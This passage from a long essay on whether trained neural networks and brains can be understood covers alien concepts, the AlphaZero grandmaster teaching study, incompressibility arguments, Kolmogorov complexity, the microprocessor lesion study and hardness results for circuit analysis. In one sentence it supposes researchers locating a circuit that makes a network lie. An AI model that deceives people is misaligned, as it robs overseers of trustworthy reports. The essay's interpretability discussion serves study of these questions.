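But the clerk doesn't need to understand what he computes. Similarly, a person could work through every step by which some other mind grasps a concept without ever acquiring the concept herself. Deutsch must also assume that people can always turn such a process into an idea of their own. The history of science gives this assumption some support, since people now understand many things that once seemed incomprehensible. But that history includes only the concepts people managed to form, so we would not expect to find in it any that they can't form.

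Time is also a limit. Llama 3.1 70B, the language model inside Centaur, has about 70 billion weights, and it does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each weight for every word or part of a word it produces. Someone doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 4,400 years to produce the first word. Deutsch could reply that people don't understand things by performing every step. A chess player who sees a "fork" uses one idea where a beginner has to work through several moves. This is a good answer when the steps can be grouped into a few larger ideas, but universality doesn't guarantee that they always can be.

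Deutsch's claim that humans can explain everything explicable also depends on what "explicable" means. If it means "explicable to humans", the claim is true by definition. If it means "explicable to some possible mind", the claim is substantial but still a conjecture.

### Alien concepts

McGinn distinguishes problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that some kinds of mind could solve and others could not. If problems of the second kind exist, a machine might have concepts that we lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this possibility with two sets, where C<sub>H</sub> contains the concepts that a human understands and C<sub>M</sub> contains the concepts that a machine uses.

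| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| C<sub>M</sub> ∩ C<sub>H</sub> | Concepts that both have |
| C<sub>M</sub> \ C<sub>H</sub> | Concepts that the machine has and the human does not |
| C<sub>A</sub>, a part of C<sub>M</sub> \ C<sub>H</sub> | Alien concepts, which nobody can translate into terms a human could grasp |

The difference between new concepts and alien ones matters most. Nobody in 1800 had the concept of an electron, and no combination of the ideas of the time could have expressed it well. People later learned it, along with a good deal of new physics. So a concept missing from our vocabulary today may be merely new, and it is alien only if we still can't grasp it after good teaching.

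Ayonrinde and Jaburi then state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, in two forms. The strong form says that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence if the knowledge implicit in it falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form says that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms allow people unlimited time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

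They acknowledge that they offer no argument for either form. They also leave the complexity class undefined, which makes the strong form hard to test, because its defenders could always say that a network nobody understood lay outside the class. But they think their field depends on the weak form, and write that if it is false, people who study the mechanisms of trained networks should think about working on something else.

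That standard may be too strict. A doctor can find a tumour without understanding most of what goes on in the patient's body. Researchers might likewise identify the one circuit that makes a network lie, even if they could not grasp most of its other concepts. They would fail only if those concepts were involved in everything they wanted to know.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts, because people have studied it for centuries and the best programs play far better than any human. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet it came to share many of our concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between AlphaZero's activations and the ideas that human players use.

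The overlap may be only partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent from its deeper layers. They call the deeper representations alien, but these may not be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, since nobody had tried to teach people what those layers contain.

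Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did try to teach people. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. Let z⁺ be its activations at some move of the chosen line and z⁻ those at the same move of the worse one. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v, as many of them zero as possible, for which

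v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every move, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If z⁺ were (2, 5, 1) and z⁻ were (2, 1, 1), for example, v = (0, 1, 0) would give 5 against 1. The chosen plan has more of whatever v measures. Other plans work by avoiding something, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, training it on positions that illustrated the concept and testing it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Patterns found in human games could describe 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games, so the researchers dropped those too, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the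 original candidates.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept in each stage. First they tried to find the best move themselves. Then they saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would play. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept.

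| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen, the strongest piece, for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate gain. Players normally avoid such a trade. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

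The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, and they call the study a proof of concept. A cruder test, which ignores the size of each change, gives weaker support. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about one time in nine.

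The grandmaster study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games only when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think that players this strong already look for such moves.

The larger problem for Explanatory Optimism is how Schut and colleagues selected the concepts. They kept only those that another program could learn and that lie along a single direction. The result suggests that some machine concepts are new to people without being alien, but we can't infer from it how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien. Schut and colleagues also admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters became better at finding the moves,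 which is a kind of understanding if understanding is a skill, as de Regt holds, but nobody could state what they had learned.

### Machines as teachers

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves but could not interact with it, which was a limitation of the study as first described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Language models can answer questions, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that they teach their own concepts in conversation, giving examples and quizzing the learner to find out what she has missed. Researchers would then test her on new cases. In chess, for example, they would measure her understanding by how often she agrees with the machine about whether a position shows the concept.

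This tests whether she can recognise the concept, though she might do so by a shortcut, as Centaur may have done with human choices. The evidence would be stronger if she also played better. Go players have improved since AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to players abandoning traditional strategies after seeing the program's unconventional moves, and adds that newer models can explain their moves in English.

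Such explanations may not teach people anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out the computer scientist Donald Michie's standard for machine learning in three grades. A weak learning machine improves its predictions with data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one also teaches it to people, so that they perform measurably better than they could by studying the data alone.

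In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first machine to meet the highest standard. Their participants could not reliably work out a relation from examples, but they could apply it to new cases after reading the definition a program had learned. The program's rules were already short and logical, which helped. People also had to write templates by hand to put such rules into words, and each new subject requires an expert to do this.

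*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to have language models write the explanations instead. One group of people studies examples alone and another studies the machine's explanation. The explanation has worked if

(average score with the explanation) − (average score without it) > 0,

by more than chance would produce. The subject was a strategy for active learning, which means choosing which examples to ask about next. The explanations did not yet suffice to teach it. That is a result about language models of 2025 and one kind of task, so it says little about what later models could teach. But it does show that a fluent explanation can leave people no better at the task.

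### When people can only check

If an AI system one day had a correct explanation of the human brain, in concepts that no human could learn, people could still test its predictions. The system might predict that stimulating certain cells would stop a patient's tremor, and a surgeon could stimulate them to find out.

Mathematicians have faced a mild version of this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy and can check the program, but nobody has taken in every case. With an alien explanation of the brain, people would not understand the strategy either. They also could not check it once and for all, as they can a proof, because a theory that has passed every test so far may fail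 the next one.

This might satisfy the criteria of prediction and control. Surgeons would stop patients' tremors. But people would be trusting the system because of its record, which would be least helpful for a treatment unlike any tried before. Most patients already accept treatments they don't understand, but today someone else can usually explain and criticise at least part of the reasoning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the loss of this ability "epistemic disempowerment", which means living in a world built on knowledge that no human has.

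The system could also offer a simpler theory that people can follow, as Yarkoni's machine did. People could compare its predictions with those of the full explanation to learn how often, and in which cases, the simpler theory fails. They would understand the brain about as well as someone who knows only the textbook formula understands a pendulum, except that nobody could teach them the correction.

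## Whether what a brain has learned can be stated briefly

An explanation of the brain might use only concepts that people already have and still be too long for anyone to take in. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think this may well be true of the brain. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define an artificial network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suspect that brains are similar, so people may come to understand how a brain learns but not what it has learned.

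### The argument from incompressibility

Their reasoning has five steps.

1. To understand a system, people need a compact description of it.
2. A system that copes with a complicated world needs a great deal of information from that world.
3. Most of that information cannot be shortened.
4. So no compact description of the system will also do what the system does.
5. So people cannot understand the trained system as a whole.

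Tic-tac-toe shows what Lillicrap and Kording mean by a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games, yet anyone who follows three rules will never lose. Go players have written instruction books for centuries without finding a similarly short set of rules. Lillicrap and Kording think good play in Go depends on so many rules that, whichever few a player has learned, the rest still make a large difference to how well they play.

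Much of what people know about the world seems just as hard to condense. For example, balloons may be rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and the one in a famous song is red. Nobody could work these facts out from a principle. People know some 30,000 kinds of object. If they knew only a paragraph about each, say 1,000 characters, that would come to 30 million characters, or about fifty novels. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the true figure is much higher.

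They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 researchers could not readily shrink these networks below about 100,000 parameters, and the small versions were no easier to understand than the large ones.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same reasoning to newer models, whose weights take up terabytes. A description about a paragraph long would take up less than a kilobyte and be billions of times shorter. If one existed, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A rough summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

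### Long lists and short rules

Mathematicians have an exact measure of how far something can be shortened. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p and U is the computer that runs it. The choice of programming language makes little difference. A program can always begin with a translator from one language to another, and the translator is the same length whatever x is.

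A multiplication table for the numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, but a one- or two-line program can print it. A telephone directory may also have a million entries, but no rule can produce people's numbers from their names, so any program that prints it must contain most of it. English past tenses fall in between. The rule "add -ed" covers thousands of verbs, and a list of about 200 exceptions, such as "went" and "bought", covers the rest.

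Most possible texts, like the directory, can't be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most n − 10 digits to produce them. So fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more.

A trained network always has at least one description besides its weights. Anyone with the code, the training data and the random numbers used in training could produce the same network again, so

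K(network) ≤ code + data + random numbers + a constant,

where each term on the right is a length. For an image classifier, the data are by far the longest part, and much longer than the weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the data set the one undeniably non-compact component, and raises the question of whether any description of how vision works must include all of ImageNet.

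However, the photographs contain much that no network needs to learn. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the information in several data sets a network of limited size could turn into reusable knowledge. In a collection of small images, over 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Text contained more that was worth learning, but still only a tiny fraction of the total. Lillicrap and Kording may be right that most information from the world cannot be compressed, but a system can ignore most of it, so their argument holds only if the part the system keeps cannot be compressed either.

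### Why Go is a different case

This argument doesn't apply well to Go, because a Go program needs no information from a complicated world. AlphaZero learned Go, like chess, from the rules and games against itself. Its code is short, so by Kolmogorov's measure its network contains very little information, although the weights take up megabytes. An even shorter description of perfect play is to examine every possible continuation and choose a move that leads to a win, if there is one, though no computer could ever finish the search.

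The number of possible games is also a poor guide to how briefly good play can be described. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One rule is enough for heaps of any size. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and moves so that every column has an even number of 1s.

Finzi and colleagues argue that Kolmogorov's measure gives such odd results for AlphaZero because it allows a program unlimited time to run. Someone with limited time may need a longer description. In Dennett's example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a person who could compute every step would need only the rule, while anyone else would have to learn how gliders and other patterns move and collide.

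They tested this idea on networks that had to predict a row of cells many steps ahead. Each cell changes by a simple rule that depends on its neighbours. Networks that had to answer at once learned more and more, probably about such patterns, as they got more computing power. Networks that could write out the intermediate steps did worse at first. But with enough computing power they suddenly reached a much shorter description, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step.

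So a trained system may be hard to describe because it has picked up many unconnected facts, or because it has learned shortcuts that save time. The premise that competence takes information from the world applies only to the facts. Lillicrap and Kording could still reply that the short program for Go is too slow for people to run either, so people also need the longer description. But one shortcut can cover many cases, as the idea of a fork does in chess, so a system made of shortcuts may be more orderly than a list of facts.

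Lillicrap and Kording suggest that, if trained networks are impossible to understand, researchers might look for a proof of this. Kolmogorov's measure of complexity will not provide one. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every reliable system of proof has a limit L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

1. Suppose we could prove of some string that its complexity is over a billion.
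2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves this of some string, and prints that string.
3. This program is only a few thousand digits long, so the string's complexity is at most a few thousand, which contradicts the proof.

So even if a network's weights have no short description in Kolmogorov's sense, nobody can prove it. Researchers might still prove something about a narrower class of descriptions, such as those a person could use within a lifetime.

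### The engine and its contents

At four bytes each, 100,000 parameters take up less space than many novels, which people read in a few days, so length alone can't explain why these networks are unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording note that networks for reading handwritten digits, a much simpler task, are also hard to translate into a form people can read. This suggests that weights are a bad notation for what a network has learned, though a better notation might not be short.

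People also understand many things that don't fit in a paragraph. A lawyer understands tax law without holding all of it in mind, because she knows how the parts fit together and can look up the details. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may find ways to reason about systems that can't be described briefly, though they think nobody has done so yet for trained networks.

A database shows how this could work. If a shop has records of a million customers, a programmer can understand the engine, the program that stores and finds the records, without reading any of them. If a parcel goes to Leeds by mistake, she can find the record that caused the mistake. She can explain anything the database does, even though the database as a whole has no compact description.

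In a trained neural network, the same weights store the knowledge and do the processing, and the synapses of a brain seem to do both jobs as well. Nobody can simply remove everything a network has learned and leave its processing intact. A single decision may also depend slightly on each of thousands of weights, in which case no single record holds the knowledge behind it.

But weights that do both jobs may still carry out a procedure that works for many contents. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of eight symbols. For each sequence they made a new random table of how likely each symbol was to follow each other one, and showed the network only part of it. The network could not have memorised the missing part, because it was different every time. Yet it predicted about as well as is theoretically possible. It had apparently learned to use the table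 where it could, and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far.

This is an engine in the programmer's sense, and researchers have found some circuits of this kind in language models too. In this experiment, however, the contents were in the input rather than the weights. It is harder to separate the engine from facts that the network learned in training. There is some evidence of a division in brains, since people with semantic dementia gradually forget what words mean and what objects are for, while their grammar often survives for years. The incompressibility argument is therefore stronger against a complete description of what a system knows than against an account of how it uses that knowledge.

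### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists study how brains learn. They divide a trained system into a recipe and data, and say that people can state only the recipe.

| | In an artificial network | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the units are arranged | Anatomy and types of cell |
| Learning rule | How training changes the weights | How experience changes the synapses |
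| Objective | The score that training improves | Whatever learning improves |
| Data | Photographs, text or games | A lifetime of experience |

Lillicrap and Kording expect people to be able to understand everything in this table except the data. The human genome contains at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, much of it redundant. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take more than 16,000 times as much. So the genome can't list the connections one by one. It can only set up the anatomy and the rules, and much of the rest has to come from experience and chance. They therefore want people who map brains to look for large-scale layout and recurring patterns instead of which neuron connects to which.

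A recipe is useful because engineers can use it to build the system again, change it and apply it to new problems, whereas a file of weights is of little use beyond the task the system already does. A recipe also helps people answer some what-if questions. For example, someone who knows how a classifier learned can tell that it would not recognise cows if its training photographs had included none.

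Some researchers expect much more from the objective alone. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) describes how to look for the objective of a real circuit of neurons. Researchers would guess several objectives, simulate how each would change the synapses, and see which came closest to the changes in the real circuit. If one fitted well, according to the paper, it would be "hard to imagine a higher level of complete understanding".

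Suppose a classifier mistakes a cow on a beach for a boat. Another network, trained by the same recipe on the same photographs but starting from different random weights, might get it right. The recipe is the same for both, so it can't explain why only one of them made the mistake. We also can't work out from the recipe whether the first network would have recognised the cow on grass. Similarly, natural selection explains why animals have eyes but not how a lens focuses light.

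The recipe for a brain may also be hard to find. People know the recipes for artificial networks because they wrote them. Biologists can read the whole human genome, but nobody has worked out from it how the brain learns. The wiring of the 300-neuron worm depends far more on its genes than on learning, yet researchers can't fully explain the worm either.

### The analogy with a gas

Many neuroscientists hope for a description between the recipe and the full list of weights, and they often compare it to the physics of gases. Nobody could list the position and speed of every molecule in a room, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict what the air will do. Perhaps a few well-chosen quantities would do the same for a brain.

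Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading. The molecules of a gas are alike, so swapping two changes nothing, and collisions soon erase any trace of where each has been. But each neuron may be unique, and its connections may reflect events going back to the animal's birth. An average over such cells would lose much of what makes them useful. They accept that a simple model may work for a simple job, such as the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we turn our heads. But they doubt that a simple model could recognise 30,000 kinds of object.

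They are right about gases, but a system can have a short description without resembling a gas. The gearwheels of an old cash register are not interchangeable, and the register may keep a running total from morning until closing time, yet "it adds up the prices" describes it well. Averaging is only one way to leave out detail. The stronger objection is that a model without facts about the world can't do a job that requires them, which is the incompressibility argument again. That argument rules out a small working copy of the brain, but not a short account of the steps by which a brain recognises things.

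### Reasons and short reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are more hopeful. On a page of the book's website titled *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they answer "Probably." They give their reasons more fully in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the same site.

They argue from history that scientists have often solved mysteries that seemed beyond them. Many people once believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were once again accepting a "vital principle" beyond ordinary forces. Yudkowsky had also quoted Kelvin in an earlier essay, *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, as calling the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". One reader objected that the words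 "hitherto entered on" allow that later science might succeed.

Biologists did explain life, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who thinks a mystery must be permanent because it feels deep. But some claims of impossibility have held up, such as the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and Lillicrap and Kording, unlike Kelvin, give a specific reason for their doubts. A few brief ideas about cells, enzymes and DNA explain how matter can be alive, but descriptions of a single cell's chemistry fill whole databases. If brains turn out the same way, both sides will be partly right.

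Yudkowsky and Soares' other main argument is that artificial networks work too consistently, in too many areas, to be succeeding by luck. "When AIs work, they work for reasons," they write in If Anyone Builds It. This is surely true. A classifier that guessed at random among 1,000 categories would have only a 10⁻³⁰ chance of getting ten photographs in a row right.

The explanation for a system's success may be long. A telephone directory gives the right number every time because it contains all the numbers. Success on new cases is better evidence that a system has learned a rule. If a network recognises cats in photographs taken after its training ended, its method must be shorter than a list of all the photographs it can classify. But the network's weights are already much shorter than that list, so its success doesn't show that its method has a description shorter than the weights.

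The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* is an attempt to make the idea precise. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation. The Center applies this to reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that give a different output for every input. Each circuit has 3n binary digits of input and 3n of output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

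With n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs that end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaved randomly, each would have a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros. The probability that none of them did would be roughly

(1 − 1/1,024)¹'⁰⁴⁸'⁵⁷⁶ ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has this property, some hint would convince a fast checking program, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no hint would. The hint may be longer than the circuit, provided its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. So even this version of the idea doesn't require reasons to be short enough for a person. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The Center wants explanations that an algorithm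 can use, for instance to estimate how often a network will fail.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest testing a version of it on neural networks. They show that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs if the function in each unit is nonlinear and averages zero over bell-curve inputs. Researchers could treat such networks as examples of what chance produces and look for explanations of networks that differ from them.

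Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *If Anyone Builds It* that a language model may have no complete and short description, since the same behaviour may come from machinery in many different places. They compare this to fire, which we understand even though we may never be able to predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to float away. They think people could likewise understand intelligence even if one particular mind remained a mess. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's view that the principles are easier to understand than the result.

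They are more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording about explaining what a particular brain does. They describe patients with amnesia who repeat the same joke word for word. They argue that if a patient makes the same joke about sailing every time a nurse comes in, his brain must be doing much the same calculation each time. Scientists might one day trace that calculation from the sight of the nurse, through his wish to seem clever, to a picture of a sailing boat on the wall.

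The repetition does suggest a stable cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is simple, since the joke may depend on years of memories of boats and nurses. To explain one joke, though, scientists would only have to find the memories that affected it. If only a few did, scientists could find them even if everything the man knows would fill a library.

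## Whether the right explanation could be found and recognised

To trace the patient's joke back to a few memories, scientists would need methods that lead to the right explanation and a way to recognise it. They can't easily test their methods on brains, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

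### Neuroscience on a computer chip

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had stripped several of these chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how 3,510 of the processor's transistors (electrical switches) connect. Their simulation is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three kinds of behaviour. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing, and could record or disable any transistor.

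Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip), and then fetches the next instruction. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should recover at least part of this account.

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording applied this method to a microprocessor running video games. They jammed each transistor in its "on" state, one at a time, and counted a game as disabled if it never drew its first picture.

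| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors studied.) The 186 transistors that matter to just one game aren't dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. All three games use the same adders and registers, and differ only in their instructions. A transistor matters to just one of them if that game's opening instructions happen to use it and the others' don't, and a fourth game might use it too.

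Jonas and Kording next plotted tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with some property of a stimulus or a movement, as the cosine formula does for a motor neuron. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and plotted the spikes against the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present directly helps set it. The tuning probably arises because the picture and the chip's workload both change from one stage of the game to the next, so it reveals little about what causes the brightness.

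They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Any two were almost uncorrelated, yet large groups switched together far more often than independent switches would. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose each of 64 switches comes on at random in a tenth of time steps, and a common signal also turns them all on once in a thousand steps. The correlation between any two is then below 0.01, but all 64 come on together at least once in a thousand steps. Independent switches would do so about once in 10⁶⁴ steps. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The interactions on the chip are very simple, so the pattern is a poor clue to them.

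Finally, they recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and looked for a few underlying signals, a procedure called dimensionality reduction. They put the activity over 100,000 time steps into a table X and searched for two smaller tables with

X ≈ WH,

where H contains six signals over time and W records how strongly each transistor follows each signal. The two smaller tables have about 620,000 entries between them, against 351 million in X. Jonas and Kording compared the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. So the method picked out something real. But a processor needs a clock whatever it computes, and nobody could learn from these signals that the chip adds. Jonas and Kording could put names to them only because they had the list of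 25 to begin with.

Other methods did somewhat better. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their wiring also sorted part of the chip, and some of its groups had distinct functions, though the chip physically has only one type of transistor. A statistical test for influences between regions correctly identified some of them. But for *Pitfall* it missed how the accumulator, which holds the chip's results, affects the registers, and for *Donkey Kong* it reported an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

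### How fair the test was

Jonas and Kording list several ways brains differ from chips: neurons are noisy and slow, they work in parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand than the brain, so they do little to explain why neuroscience's methods failed on the chip.

The lesion results from the 6502 make the method look worse than it is on brains. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine that plays *Space Invaders* because of the program in its memory, so there is no reason to expect any of its transistors to be specialised for one game. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised. Damage to the visual cortex, for example, impairs sight and leaves hearing intact, which tells us something about the visual cortex. But knowing where a function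 is located still falls well short of knowing how it works.

Neuroscientists could also reply that they design tasks to isolate one mental process, and that they start from theories about what the brain has to compute. Jonas and Kording did neither, since they watched the chip start up three complicated programs. They agree that the lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetical operation, and that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. What failed on the chip was mostly the analysis of data without a theory, and the paper concludes only that neuroscientists would not understand a processor "given the approaches they are currently taking". But we know to look for adders in a processor because people put them there, and neuroscientists have to get their theories of the brain some other way.

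*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had proposed using trained networks for much the same purpose. These networks acquire their abilities by learning, so they are closer to brains than a chip is. But nobody knows the correct explanation of how they work, and the paper acknowledges that we lack a suitable benchmark for understanding them.

### Counting the experiments

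A researcher without a theory might try every possible lesion, but would have to disable parts in combination as well as one at a time, because parts can stand in for one another. For example, an animal might perform some behaviour if neurons A and B both work, or if C, D and E all work. Silencing any one of the five would change nothing, so a researcher who tried only single lesions would conclude that none of them matters. To stop the behaviour, the researcher would have to silence at least one neuron from each group. Six of the ten possible pairs include one from each.

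Silencing every possible set of neurons in a five-neuron circuit, one set per experiment, would take only 2⁵, or 32, experiments. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so it would take 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, which is tens of billions of experiments for every atom in the observable universe.

A huge number of possibilities doesn't make a problem hard by itself. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of a route planner. The number of routes across a country grows exponentially with the number of towns, but a well-known algorithm finds the shortest in a number of steps that grows only as the square. To show that a search is hard, one has to show that there is no such shortcut. Ramaswamy tried to do this for the study of neural circuits. The main ideas he needs are these, with the five neurons as an example:

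- A sufficient circuit produces the behaviour with all other neurons silent. (He calls it a degenerate circuit.)
- A minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit that contains no smaller one. AB and CDE are both minimal.
- A minimum circuit is the smallest of all, here AB.
- A vital set shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so silencing it abolishes the behaviour. A and C together are one.

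He then asks six questions, including what the minimum circuit is, which neurons are vital on their own, and how many minimal vital sets of a given size there are. In his view, a person would have to answer these quickly to claim a comprehensive understanding of how the circuit produces the behaviour.

The difficulty of these problems depends on whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that fast. Nearly all experts believe that the two differ, but nobody has proved it. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. One of them is to choose k people so that every committee in an organisation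 includes at least one of them. Finding a vital set is much the same task, with circuits in place of committees. Ramaswamy's proofs turn any case of an NP-complete problem into the wiring of an imaginary neural circuit, so that an answer about the circuit solves the original problem. A fast general method for studying circuits would therefore prove that P equals NP.

He concludes that, in general, the number of experiments must grow exponentially with the number of neurons unless P equals NP. This is a little too strong, though the corrections would not help a laboratory much. If P and NP differ, the total number of experiments and calculation steps cannot grow as slowly as a fixed power of the number of neurons, but it could still grow more slowly than exponentially. This also doesn't rule out a method that needs few experiments but an enormous calculation.

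The animal's lifespan is a far tighter limit. Ramaswamy considers one individual at a time, because brains differ in their details. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and lives for about two years, or 63 million seconds. At one experiment a second, day and night, the mouse would die before anyone had silenced each neuron once. At the same rate, a worm's life of two or three weeks would be long enough to silence all 45,451 pairs of its neurons, but not all 4.5 million sets of three. Someone with an exact simulation could ignore lifespans, but the proofs would still apply, so they matter for trained networks too.

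Neurons also feed back on one another, which makes the problem harder. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) extends the analysis to circuits with feedback. PSPACE is a class that contains NP and probably much more. A circuit of n on-off neurons with feedback can pass through as many as 2ⁿ states before its output neuron fires, so even checking a proposed answer may take too long.

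Some less ambitious questions are easy. Ramaswamy defines a quasi-minimal circuit as a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that we know it needs. One can find such a circuit by repeated halving.

1. Put the neurons in any order and silence the first half.
2. If the behaviour survives, silence more of them. If not, silence fewer. Each trial halves the range still in question.
3. Stop at the neuron whose silencing, added to all those before it, first abolishes the behaviour. That neuron and all those after it form the circuit.

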